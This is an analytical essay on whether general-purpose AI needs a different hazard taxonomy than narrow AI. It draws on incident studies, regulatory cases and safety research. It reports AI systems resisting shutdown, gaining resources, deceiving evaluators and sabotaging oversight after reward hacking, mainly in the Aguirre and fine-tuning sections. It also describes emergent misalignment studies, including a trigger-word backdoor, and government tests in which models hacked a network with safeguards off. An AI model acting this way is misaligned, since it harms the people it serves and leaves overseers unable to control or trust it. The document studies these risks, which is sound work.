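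Over-reliance is harder to test for before release. In the example, only 5 of the 8,915 unflagged scans show the disease, or about 1 in 1,800. A radiologist who starts to skim unflagged scans will be right almost every time, so experience will reinforce the habit. A miss by the software, which would otherwise delay the patient's diagnosis by half an hour, can then lead the radiologist to miss the disease too.

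The trial gives some idea of how long such a patient might wait. Among patients found to have lung cancer, the median time to diagnosis was 38 days when the software and the radiologist both judged the X-ray abnormal, and 177 days when both judged it normal. Reading errors don't explain the whole gap, since about one in five lung cancers does not show up on an X-ray. In another 53 cases, the software flagged the X-ray but the radiologist's report recorded no abnormality, and these patients waited a median of 106 days. A hospital's list should therefore include unresolved disagreement between the software and the radiologist. The two differed on 30% of the X-rays in the trial.

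Harrison.ai, which sells radiology AI software, petitioned the FDA to exempt some of these products from review before sale, partly on the ground that users would readily detect changes affecting safety. The FDA refused in April 2026. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency replied that a patient's true condition may not be known until after the software has contributed to a wrong diagnosis. The agency also said that, in one category of diagnostic software, every product it cleared over several years had first been put on hold, in each case partly because of problems with performance tests or results. Many of those makers had already brought a similar product through review. The procedure works for a narrow system, but the maker has to repeat it for each new task.

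### What has gone wrong in practice

Real incidents show which hazards assessors tend to leave out. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), drew on more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. It identifies six mechanisms, the first three of them intentional:

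- *Harm by design.* The developer builds the system to do harm, as with apps that make fake nude pictures of real people.
- *Misuse.* A user turns the system to a harmful purpose that its developer did not intend. Groups of TikTok users, for example, reported posts by minority creators in large numbers so that automated moderation would remove them.
- *Attacks on AI systems.* Someone exploits a security weakness. In one experiment, flaws in Tesla's Autopilot allowed an attacker to make a car veer into oncoming traffic.
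- *AI failures.* The software makes errors, malfunctions or produces biased results.
- *Failures of human oversight.* The people who should catch the software's errors do not.
- *Integration harm.* The software works as intended but does damage in the setting where people use it.

In a random sample of 200 incidents, Hoffmann linked 89 to AI failures, more than to any other mechanism. FMEA is best at finding harms of this kind. The count is only a rough guide because the database relies on press reports, which favour dramatic events, and covers general-purpose systems as well as narrow ones. Many of the cases involve simple single-purpose software, and Hoffmann concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with capability.

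An FMEA would very probably have caught the failure in Arkansas, where the state used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received. Many recipients lost hours although their health had not changed. The software mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and its calculations were wrong for more than 19% of beneficiaries. Neither the state agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. An FMEA would have examined how the software could fail on each major condition, and a few test patients with known needs would have exposed the mistake.

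In a British case that also involved human oversight, the testing company ETS used voice recognition to find people who had sat an English test on behalf of visa applicants. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings. Two staff members had to agree before ETS declared a result invalid, and they did so for more than half of the flagged tests. The government then cancelled visas and began deportations. Any plausible limit on the share of recordings flagged would have stopped this early, because the software could be right only if almost every candidate had cheated.

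If, for illustration, each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of false flags and the two judge independently, both will confirm only 1%. If both defer to the same flag, the figure could be close to 10%, and the second reviewer adds almost nothing. Aircraft engineers check for this problem with common mode analysis, which looks for a shared cause that could defeat several safeguards at once. An assessor who borrowed only FMEA from aviation could easily have counted the two reviewers as two independent safeguards.

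Chicago police introduced ShotSpotter, which listens for gunfire, and a later evaluation found that it led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice as many as before. Officers took longer to reach people who had called 911 and were less likely to make an arrest when they got there. This harm did not depend on a malfunction, so an FMEA limited to broken parts would have missed it. The FDA's list for X-ray software includes the same hazard, since patients can wait longer when the software flags somebody else. An FMEA can find integration harm if the assessor asks who gets less attention because of each alert.

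Starbucks's scheduling software harmed people who were not its users. It matched staff to predicted customer numbers and gave workers erratic hours at short notice, so they could not plan their lives or count on a steady income. An assessor who considered only the managers using the software would have found little wrong with it. In *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, Scott and Yampolskiy (2019) rate this failure as trivially preventable, though they concede that such ratings are partly subjective.

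They rate the harm from COMPAS, a program that US courts used to predict reoffending, as preventable only with great difficulty. COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. The subgroup tests that the FDA requires for X-ray software would have revealed that gap, although fixing it is harder than finding it. Starbucks could probably have identified its hazard by asking a few baristas about their working week.

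## Whether general capability makes the hazards different in kind

Starbucks's scheduling software and COMPAS each did one job, and an assessor could have found most of their hazards by studying that job. People who say that general-purpose systems are different in kind may mean any of three things:

- *New harms.* General-purpose systems cause kinds of harm that narrow systems do not.
- *New routes.* General-purpose systems cause familiar harms in ways that narrow systems cannot.
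- *A broken method.* Assessors can no longer find the hazards by working through the system's task.

A chatbot might write messages that trick a pensioner into sending money to a stranger. Fraud is an old harm, but this way of causing it is new, because narrow systems such as spelling checkers and spam filters could not have written the messages. Hazard assessment still works in this case, because anyone who assesses a program that writes fluent letters will soon think of fraud.

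If general-purpose AI causes new harms, the taxonomy needs new categories, and if it causes familiar harms by new routes, the existing categories need new causes. If the assessment method fails for general-purpose AI, assessors have no reliable way to fill in either. There is good evidence for new routes and for a failure of method, though part of the problem with the method is neglect. There is little evidence of new harms, and the only serious candidate is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system.

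### Contexts that nobody envisioned

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky use a toaster to describe how engineers usually make things safe. The designer imagines how bread will react to the heating element. If someone puts a cloth in the slot, it may catch fire, because nothing in the toaster represents its purpose. The builders of a nuclear reactor likewise imagine failing valves and overheating cores, and design the reactor to keep these events from becoming catastrophes.

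Deep Blue, the chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov, already departs from this pattern. Its programmers could not store a good move for every position, because there are too many positions and a program limited to their own ideas would have played no better than they did. They gave up predicting its individual moves and relied on predicting that the moves would lead to a win.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky extend the point to general AI:

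1. Engineers make a machine safe by envisioning the situations it will meet and designing for them.
2. A general system will meet situations that neither its designers nor its users envisioned.
3. So nobody can specify its safe behaviour action by action. The specification has to refer to consequences ("do nothing that leads to harm"), and it only works if the system can foresee the consequences of its actions.

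In "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence", Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine an engineer who has no idea whether a new aeroplane will flap its wings or fill itself with helium, but who promises that the design is very safe. Inspectors of a general AI would be in a similar position. They could not check what the system does in every setting, so they would have to check what it is trying to achieve.

Deep Blue, a narrow system, also acted unpredictably, so unpredictability cannot be what sets general systems apart. The difference is that a general system's goal includes avoiding harm, which no rulebook defines, and the consequences of its advice can appear years later in another country. In chess, the rules define a win completely, and no move can hurt anyone away from the board. Developers do write detailed descriptions of how their models should behave, as Ziosi and colleagues report, but researchers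 still disagree about whose values those descriptions should contain.

Narrow systems can also surprise their makers. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a bank whose mortgage program never sees an applicant's race yet rejects black applicants, perhaps because it uses their previous addresses. But the program can only approve or reject, so every surprise is a wrong approval or a wrong rejection, and an auditor can spot the pattern by comparing approval rates by race, even without knowing the cause. A general-purpose system can surprise its maker with a kind of action that nobody thought to monitor. This difference supports the claims that general capability creates new routes to harm and that the usual method of anticipating hazards fails. It doesn't show that the harms are new, since a fire started by an unforeseen action is still an ordinary fire.

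A more practical objection is that engineers who cannot foresee every situation can still restrict what a system is able to do. For example, they can prevent it from emptying a bank account by denying it access to the account. Such limits remove many hazards, but they work less well against bad advice, because a chatbot that only produces text can still cause harm when people act on what it writes. If it tells a parent the wrong dose of a medicine, the parent may give that dose to a child.

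### The missing task

The developer of a loan program can hold back the records of some past borrowers during training, then check the program's predictions against who repaid. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point out that a fixed task gives such a test three useful properties. The test is *targeted*, because it measures the job the software is for. It is *well scoped*, because it covers the inputs the software will receive, and *reproducible*, because another evaluator with the same data and metric will get the same result. Their argument runs:

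1. Tests have these properties because the system has a defined task.
2. Developers train a general-purpose model towards a broad objective, such as predicting the next word, and not for any particular use.
3. So tests of a general-purpose model lose all three properties, and results from before release are a poor guide to the harm the model will do in use.

Without a target, evaluators measure general abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions that bear little resemblance to real work. The scope of testing also grows, as some illustrative numbers show. The X-ray triage software had one use, one group of users and two machines, so there were two combinations to test. If the assessor of a chatbot can name 40 uses, 5 groups of users and 6 arrangements of tools and instructions, there are 40 × 5 × 6 = 1,200 combinations, and customers may find new uses soon after release.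 Results are also harder to reproduce because small changes in the instructions, or some extra training, can change how the model performs on what seems to be the same task.

Tests of narrow systems go wrong too. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a program from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which in effect gave away the answer. The failure could still be measured because the program had a defined task, and hospitals knew which patients had sepsis and could count the misses. The argument from the missing task therefore still holds, since a general-purpose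 chatbot has no single task against which to count its misses.

An evaluator can restore all three properties by choosing one use, fixing the instructions and tools, and testing the finished product. Wang and colleagues would probably agree, since they want oversight to concentrate on uses, but they would still class a model fine-tuned for a single prediction as general-purpose. That definition doesn't suit listing hazards, because evaluators can test a model fine-tuned to read X-rays, with no text box, in the same way as any other narrow program.

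Assessing a general-purpose model becomes difficult before testing, when the assessor defines the scope. Ziosi and colleagues cite a standard that lists the people whom driverless cars may affect, including pedestrians, taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates. Nobody can write an equivalent list for a general-purpose model, because the people affected depend on what customers build with it. The boundaries of the assessment are also unclear. A company that fine-tunes a model is both a user and a producer of it, and there is no standard way to list the components a product relies on or to decide who is responsible for the connections between them.

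Ziosi and colleagues' classification of open problems gives mixed support to the view that established risk management methods fail for general-purpose AI. Of the nine problems in their chapters on scope and risk identification, they label four as conflicts with established risk management, four as failures to apply agreed methods, and one as a lack of scientific consensus. The failures of application include foreseeable misuse, and they report that most organisations do not systematically list ways their systems could be misused. Their list is only illustrative, so the even split means little by itself, but it suggests that an assessor should seriously try the old methods before declaring them useless.

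Wang and colleagues say that general-purpose AI raises legal concerns that were absent or minor with task-specific AI. Their examples include copies of protected artworks, invented libels, fraud with cloned voices, and help with biological or chemical weapons. Nearly all of these are old harms done in new ways, since people copied, libelled and defrauded one another long before computers. They also write that general-purpose AI carries a risk of catastrophe that task-specific AI does not. This second claim does concern a new harm, but several narrow systems count against it.

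### A failure without recovery

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, list AI failures from 1959 to 2016. (The second author seems to be a joke about Microsoft's spelling checker.) They draw a rule from the list: "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X." For narrow software this is a quick way to find hazards. Sarcasm detectors will take jokes literally, and hiring software will pick weak candidates. For general AI, X is nearly everything, so the rule yields no usable list, which is one more sign of a broken method. The paper's main argument, though, is about severity:

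1. Every security system eventually fails.
2. When a narrow system fails, people can usually bear the loss and learn from it.
3. A single failure of a superintelligent system, one far more able than people, could end in human extinction.
4. So the safeguards on such a system must never fail, which is impossible.

The claim that every security system eventually fails rests on a long list of forged signatures, prison escapes and hacked computers, which doesn't establish a law. If a safeguard has a 1% chance of failing each year, it has about a 37% chance of lasting a century (0.99^100), and over a long enough period it will almost certainly fail. But if engineers halve the yearly risk every year, from 1% to 0.5% to 0.25% and so on, the total chance of failure stays below 2% however long one waits. Whether failure is inevitable therefore depends on whether safety improves faster than attacks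 do, which can't be determined from past break-ins.

The contrast between narrow and general systems is even weaker. The paper's own list includes a 1983 incident in which a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported an American nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. The system was narrow, yet if the Soviet leadership had acted on its report, recovery might have been impossible. General-purpose chatbots, by contrast, make mistakes every day that people notice and correct. Whether people can recover from a failure depends on what the system controls, how quickly the damage spreads and how capable the system is, all of which are distinct from generality.

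A better version of the argument is that one general-purpose model can run inside thousands of products, so a single flaw could disrupt hospitals, banks and power companies on the same day. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an agent in control of almost every consumer device could cause a catastrophic loss of data, though they regard such concentrated power as the bigger problem. Narrow software can also fail this way. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Generality makes shared dependence more likely but is not necessary for it, so a taxonomy should record whether people could recover from each harm, whichever kind of system causes it.

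### Generality combined with autonomy and ability

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the source of the three scales of autonomy, generality and intelligence, places the danger where all three are high. Aguirre begins with what a developer can predict. Nobody can foresee the moves of a top chess program, but everyone knows that it will play chess. With a general-purpose system, the subjects it can handle and the sorts of things it does may also come as a surprise. The rest of the argument goes roughly like this:

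1. Nobody can fully predict what a general system will do.
2. If the system is also autonomous, it acts without a person approving each step, and if it is highly able, it usually succeeds.
3. A competent agent with almost any goal has reason to gain resources and to stop people from shutting it down.
4. Developers have no reliable way to make such a system obey people or care about them.
5. So people are likely to lose control of systems that combine high levels of all three properties.

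In *Engineering the future*, a later chapter of the essay, Aguirre grades systems by how many of three properties they have: autonomy, generality and ability. An auction-bidding bot has only autonomy, a small language model only generality, and the Go program AlphaGo only ability, so these are the least worrying. Systems with two of the properties carry more risk, and Aguirre wants nobody to build systems with all three at superhuman levels until someone can guarantee their safety. The count is a crude guide because it doesn't account for where people use the system. The early-warning software of 1983, for example, would get a reassuring grade because it was narrow and could only raise an alarm.

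Generality seems to matter for loss of control. A trading program may act alone and outperform every human trader, yet have no means of resisting its operators. To resist them, it would have to recognise that they meant to switch it off, find another computer and obtain a password, and only a broad system has all of those skills. Computer worms already spread against people's wishes, but only in the ways their authors programmed. If this argument is right, generality is necessary but not sufficient for a system to resist its operators in this way.

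Some of the evidence for the argument is weak. Aguirre offers ChatGPT's refusal to help mix a poison as an early case of AI not doing what its user asks, but concedes that the refusal is deliberate. A model that refuses because its developer trained it to is hardly out of control. Experiments in which models deceive their evaluators or evade shutdown are much more relevant.

Whether loss of control is a new harm depends on how harm is defined. As ISO/IEC understands harm, loss of control is an event, and the deaths or losses that follow it are familiar harms with a new cause. But many people would call it a harm if humanity permanently lost the ability to decide its own future, even if nobody died. A taxonomy can accommodate both views by listing loss of control as an event and the permanent loss of self-government as a separate consequence.

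The other dangers on Aguirre's list include mass unemployment, surveillance, large volumes of false media, and concentrated wealth and power. Governments and companies have caused all of these with older technology, and Aguirre says that existing AI is already causing many of them. Greater scale can still make a hazard much more severe without changing its category in the taxonomy. A secret police force that employs people to read letters has to choose whose letters to read, while one with capable software could read everybody's.

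### Catastrophes from narrow systems

Narrow AI systems could also cause catastrophes, so a taxonomy for them should include catastrophic risks. Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger, in their paper on global catastrophic risks from AI, describe several scenarios that require only narrow AI, such as armies of autonomous drones and computer viruses that use narrow AI to attack infrastructure. These are scenarios, not forecasts, but narrow software that could cause a catastrophe already exists, such as specialised design tools in chemistry and biology.

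In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported an experiment with a program they normally used to design medicines. The program penalised molecules it predicted to be toxic. When the researchers reversed the penalty, the program proposed 40,000 molecules in less than six hours, including the nerve agent VX and new molecules with a higher predicted toxicity. The researchers made none of them, so the new molecules' actual effects are unknown.

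Biological design tools raise a similar problem. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers led by Bruce Wittmann reported in *Science* that they had used protein-design software to rewrite toxins and other dangerous proteins, changing their sequences in ways likely to preserve their shapes. The screening programs that companies use to check orders for synthetic DNA missed many of the new versions. After an update, the programs still missed about 3% of the versions most likely to work. The team ran the tests on computers and made no toxins.

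These tools are narrow, like AlphaFold, and an assessor could have found their most serious hazard with the ordinary method of asking what would happen if someone wanted the opposite of the intended result. A narrow system can therefore be catastrophically dangerous even when the ordinary method for listing its hazards works well.

Wang and colleagues distinguish AI that lets non-experts make known biological weapons from AI that helps to create deadlier ones. They attribute both dangers to general-purpose AI, but specialised tools seem at least as relevant to the second. For a non-expert, a chatbot is more useful than a specialised tool, because they need help with many different steps and may not know how to run the tool. In both cases, the attacker still has to obtain materials and use a laboratory.

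### Incident records and "normal technology"

The incident study by Hoffmann found that harm has so far correlated only weakly with capability, which seems to count against every argument for a difference in kind. But the finding is a judgement from examples, and the study does not calculate a correlation. To do so, one would have to know how many systems of each kind are in use. Suppose 1,000 narrow systems cause 100 incidents and 50 general-purpose systems cause 40. The narrow systems have caused more harm in total, but each general-purpose system is eight times as likely to have caused an incident. (These figures are invented.)

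The study also leaves out harms that do not occur as separate incidents, such as the effect of AI on students who rely on it too much, and a record of past harm cannot include a catastrophe that has not happened yet. Capability also differs from generality, since AlphaGo was highly capable but could only play Go. The examples do show that simple software can ruin lives, so a taxonomy that covered only the most advanced models would miss cases like the cuts to home care in Arkansas.

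On new routes to harm, Hoffmann is closer to the view that general capability makes the hazards different in kind. Malicious misuse in the database more often involves general-purpose models, which are easy to misuse because they do so many things well. The study also describes a trade-off that is rarely as sharp in purely narrow systems. A safeguard that stops a model from writing phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords, is likely to stop it from writing some legitimate emails too, because both require the same ability.

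Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a normal technology, meaning that it resembles electricity or the internet, which also transformed society, and that people can keep control of it without drastic measures. They argue that risks arise mainly when people put AI to use, and that in high-stakes fields they do so slowly. They found mostly decades-old statistical techniques in about 50 kinds of software that make decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour. Slow adoption gives regulators in each sector time to respond. After the 2010 flash crash, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new curbs on trading, such as automatic halts.

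Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability from *power*, the ability to change one's surroundings. Aguirre expects very capable systems to acquire power. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can prevent this by deciding what each system has access to, and that engineers already know how. Engineers can give a program only the access its task requires, make its actions reversible, and design it to fall back to a safe state when it malfunctions.

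The disagreement is mainly about whether people will keep withholding power from systems that work well. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market to help, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. That may hold for systems that fail often, but a system that is right almost every time will succeed commercially, and its users will then have good reason to stop checking it, like the radiologist who skims the unflagged scans. Companies can also profit from unsafe practices while others are harmed. The essay acknowledges this and cites meatpacking, mining and steamboats as cases where this happened and regulation could address it.

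"AI as Normal Technology" bases its optimism about control partly on two predictions, that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If the prediction about persuasion is wrong, withholding power from AI would be harder, because a sufficiently persuasive system could talk its operators into giving it more access.

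Even if AI is a normal technology in the sense used in "AI as Normal Technology", the method for listing hazards may still be broken. Reversible actions and safe defaults limit the damage from failures but do not help an assessor predict them. The essay describes two failures that look obvious in hindsight. The developers of an early Bing chatbot evidently did not anticipate long conversations, in which it behaved erratically, and Google seems never to have tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures. Better use of guidewords might have caught the long conversations, since "more" is a standard guideword. It is harder to see which procedure would have led a tester to historical figures among all the things people might want a picture of.

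### General ability from bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler describes collections of specialised services that would provide general ability without a single general system. Each service would have a defined task and limited time and resources, and none would need broad goals of its own. One service would develop new services, so the collection could keep expanding to meet new needs.

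If this is right, much of Aguirre's case for loss of control applies only to one way of building AI. *Engineering the future* recommends a similar alternative, which is to combine limited components whose work people can monitor. It would also require the developer of any part that acts autonomously to state the probability of a given failure and justify that number, as engineers do in other safety-critical fields.

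When AI is built as a set of bounded services, assessors can again use the ordinary method of hazard assessment on each service, but not on the whole system. Twenty services form 190 possible pairs, and there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to run three different services in sequence. An assessor can examine every service and perhaps every pair, but hardly every longer sequence.

The other difficulty is commercial. Companies have found it convenient to train one broad model for translation, programming and customer service instead of building a separate model for each. A defender of Drexler can answer that a company can still offer a broad model as a bounded service, with short sessions and few permissions. That is good advice, but the developer has to keep choosing to follow it, and customers who want an agent to handle a whole job will press for longer sessions and more permissions.

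### Rules for uses or rules for models

Wang and colleagues argue that because general-purpose models have such varied uses, rules should target those uses and their consequences. Narrow systems for hiring, lending and housing all help to make decisions about people, so they raise similar concerns about fairness and explanation, and one set of rules can cover them. The uses of a general-purpose model have no such common concern. A children's story may be unsuitable for children, a legal draft may cite invented cases, and code may contain a security hole. These uses share only technical features, such as the model's size or training compute, which are poor indicators of harm.

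They support this with an example from agriculture. EU law regulates crops that breeders have altered with recombinant DNA technology, which inserts or edits chosen genes. Some seed producers avoided these rules by using chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may produce crops that are at least as risky. A compute threshold could likewise encourage AI developers to design systems that fall below it.

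Some faults in a model appear wherever it is used. If it tends to invent facts, the law firm, the clinic and the school that use it will all have the same problem, and probably none of them can retrain it. Criminals also won't seek approval for their uses. Wang and colleagues accept part of this. They say that developers should not escape responsibility, and they allow rules on the technology itself if rules on uses are impractical, the harm is severe and plausibly due to the technology, and the benefits of the rule outweigh its costs. They think the risk of catastrophe can justify such rules.

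Even if the paper's legal argument is right, a taxonomy still has to cover both models and the products built on them. The case for regulating a technology directly can also apply to narrow AI. One of the paper's own examples is facial recognition, a narrow technology that some scholars want to ban outright.

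## What tests of current general systems show

Experiments on current models by developers, academics and government testers bear on these arguments. Nearly all these experiments used only general-purpose models, so comparing them with narrow systems means asking what a program that reads X-rays or processes loans could have done in the same test.

### Hacking skill and general skill

The Chinese company Moonshot planned to publish the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Nobody can recall a model after people have downloaded it, so Moonshot first tried to reduce the model's hacking ability by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports scores from the company's in-house test, in which a model has to exploit real software flaws. The released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared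 with 90.5% for a version trained with that material included and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3.

Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's hacking skill rose steadily as Moonshot extended the later stages of training. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The company removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks. Because the model had practised on security exercises, the 90.5% was not purely a by-product of general skill, and Maier's statement that nobody trained it to hack on purpose is a little generous.

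The 81% is better evidence. K3.1 Pro beat K3 by 57.2 points when trained with the security data and by 47.7 points without it, so about five sixths of the improvement remained. Some of that may still rest on security knowledge, because K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, and K3's training data presumably already included security material. Removing the security data also looks more effective when measured by failures, since the share of unsolved tasks doubled from 9.5% to 19%.

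Few assessors would have guessed from ordinary coding scores that the hacking score had more than doubled. In the announcement on its Kimi site, Moonshot reports that its score for long coding projects rose from 55.95% to 61.2% from K3 to its successor, though the comparison is loose because the coding and hacking tests have different scales. The results are also evidence against a simple rule that coding skill always brings hacking skill. K3 was nearly as good as its successor at long projects but solved only a third of the hacking tasks. It also did much worse than leading American models at exploiting software flaws in government tests, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

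Developers of a general coding assistant have to list hacking as a hazard even if they never wanted it to have that skill, and removing the obvious training data isn't enough to take hacking off the list. Developers of X-ray triage software don't have this problem, because their system could train on another million images without learning anything about breaking into the hospital's network.

The strongest current models can do more than solve test exercises with isolated flaws. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a trial on a simulated company network. The institute, part of the British government, designed the network to resist likely attacks and did not plant a way in. Its researchers switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs without human help. EconoTimes'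 *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute had already concluded, after testing an earlier OpenAI model, that hacking skill increasingly comes as a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy. The new results fit that view but can't establish it, because they compare finished models that differ in many ways. Moonshot changed one part of the training and measured the difference, so its experiment is more informative about the cause.

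Nobody was defending the simulated network, and Thesis9 notes that a setup error gave the model a head start. All twelve runs succeeded, but they used a single network and are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%. The trial therefore measured the hazard. To estimate the risk to a real company, an assessor would also have to consider the safeguards on the public version, the company's security staff and how many people would try such an attack.

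### Training on one task changes behaviour on others

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole and did not mention it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%. The researchers called the effect *emergent misalignment*.

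A control model fine-tuned on secure code did not change in this way. Neither did one trained on the same insecure answers after the researchers rewrote the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The insecure code alone therefore can't explain the effect. The difference seems to be what the answers imply about whoever gives them, since showing students a security hole is helpful but hiding one in a customer's software is not.

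In another version, the model learned to write insecure code only when the request contained a particular trigger word. It then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions that contained the word and behaved normally otherwise, so a tester who did not know the word would have found nothing wrong.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it from code to advice in eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each field they wrote three sets of answers with the help of a model: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. Fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer made the model misbehave broadly, slightly more so when the errors were subtle, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request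 for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Two further experiments at OpenAI rule out simple explanations for the misalignment. A version of GPT-4o without safety training changed about as much after fine-tuning, so the effect is not just a loss of safety training. The second experiment used reinforcement learning, in which the model under training writes its own answers and receives only a score. The model still became broadly misaligned when the score rewarded wrong answers, so the effect does not depend on malicious traits carried over in the wording of another model's answers.

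Other researchers have since reproduced the effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice. Each model answered 168 questions outside those subjects eight times, and the rates of misaligned answers were 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3%.

The leading explanation is that the fine-tuning brings out a character the model had already learned. Language models learn from text by all kinds of people, including cruel or dishonest people who would give harmful advice. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for signs of such a character with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Increasing it made the original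 GPT-4o misbehave, and reducing it suppressed the misbehaviour in fine-tuned models.

The best causal evidence comes from *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). The experimenters identified a small set of directions in the model's internal activity that corresponded to such a persona and blocked them throughout fine-tuning. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking an equally large set of random directions left it at 27.5%, so the drop depended on which directions were blocked. The persona may be only part of the explanation, though. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some features linked to the ordinary assistant weaken during fine-tuning, and that restoring them can realign the model.

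*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that some questions bring out the effect much more than others, and that a model's internal activity before the fine-tuning partly predicts which ones. A tester who asks only a few questions could easily miss it.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, doubt that the phenomenon is robust. They fine-tuned a model with 14 billion parameters on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 examples of safe advice seemed to remove most of the misalignment, and the model resisted the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again. This casts serious doubt on claims that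 further training reverses the misalignment, including the finding by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI that about 200 harmless examples are enough. It casts less doubt on the effect itself, which Rao and colleagues reproduced.

They also ran a standard test that sends a model harmful requests, and it showed no strong sign of misalignment. The model had become more likely to give harmful answers to innocent questions, but its responses to harmful requests had changed little. Safety tests that consist only of harmful requests can therefore miss the change.

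These results do not show that ordinary fine-tuning makes models malicious. The controls trained on correct data showed no such misalignment. The researchers created the bad data on purpose and chose many of the questions because they might bring out misalignment. With data written by people, the OpenAI team found broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Nobody was hurt, and another model assigned most of the scores.

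Training can also go wrong in a similar way by accident. In reinforcement learning, a model can find a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the task, such as reading the answers from a file that someone forgot to remove. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes a large run of such training, cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which shortcuts learned in real coding exercises led to wider misbehaviour, including sabotage. The OpenAI team found that shortcuts led to more deception and sabotage of oversight, but not to broad misalignment. Opportunities for shortcuts are common. The *Avalon-M1* developers made 305 fixes to their own exercises during the run, and some of the public exercises they used had exposed the answers.

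A loan program trained on wrong records will make wrong loan decisions, but the fault can't affect other subjects because the program only makes loan decisions. In a general model, a fault in one company's medical data might alter the answers to questions about money. This is good evidence that generality creates new routes to harm, and a reason for assessors to test some tasks that the new data did not cover after any fine-tuning.

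### Reliability is uneven

Aviation engineers can give a fuel gauge a single failure rate because it does one thing. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) shows how misleading a single rate can be for a general model. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions that most people can answer in about a minute, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, and questions within a family differ only in details such as names, order or layout. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

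The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers also calculated a stricter score, the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right if it answers each of the four questions in a family four times. For one question with *c* correct answers out of six, the chance that four answers drawn from those six are all correct is

(number of ways to choose 4 from *c*) ÷ (number of ways to choose 4 from 6)

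A question's score is 1 if all six answers were correct, 1/3 if five were, and 1/15 if four were. The family's score is the product of its four questions' scores. A model that makes one mistake in its 24 answers to a family gets 96% of them right, but its score for that family is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1/3, or 33%.

On this measure the five best models averaged 86%. Some of the drop is expected, because a model that sometimes errs is less likely to answer correctly 16 times than once. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors fell at random, it would get all 16 answers right only about 61% of the time. The real models did better because they answered most questions correctly every time and repeatedly got the same few wrong.

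The scores also vary greatly by subject:

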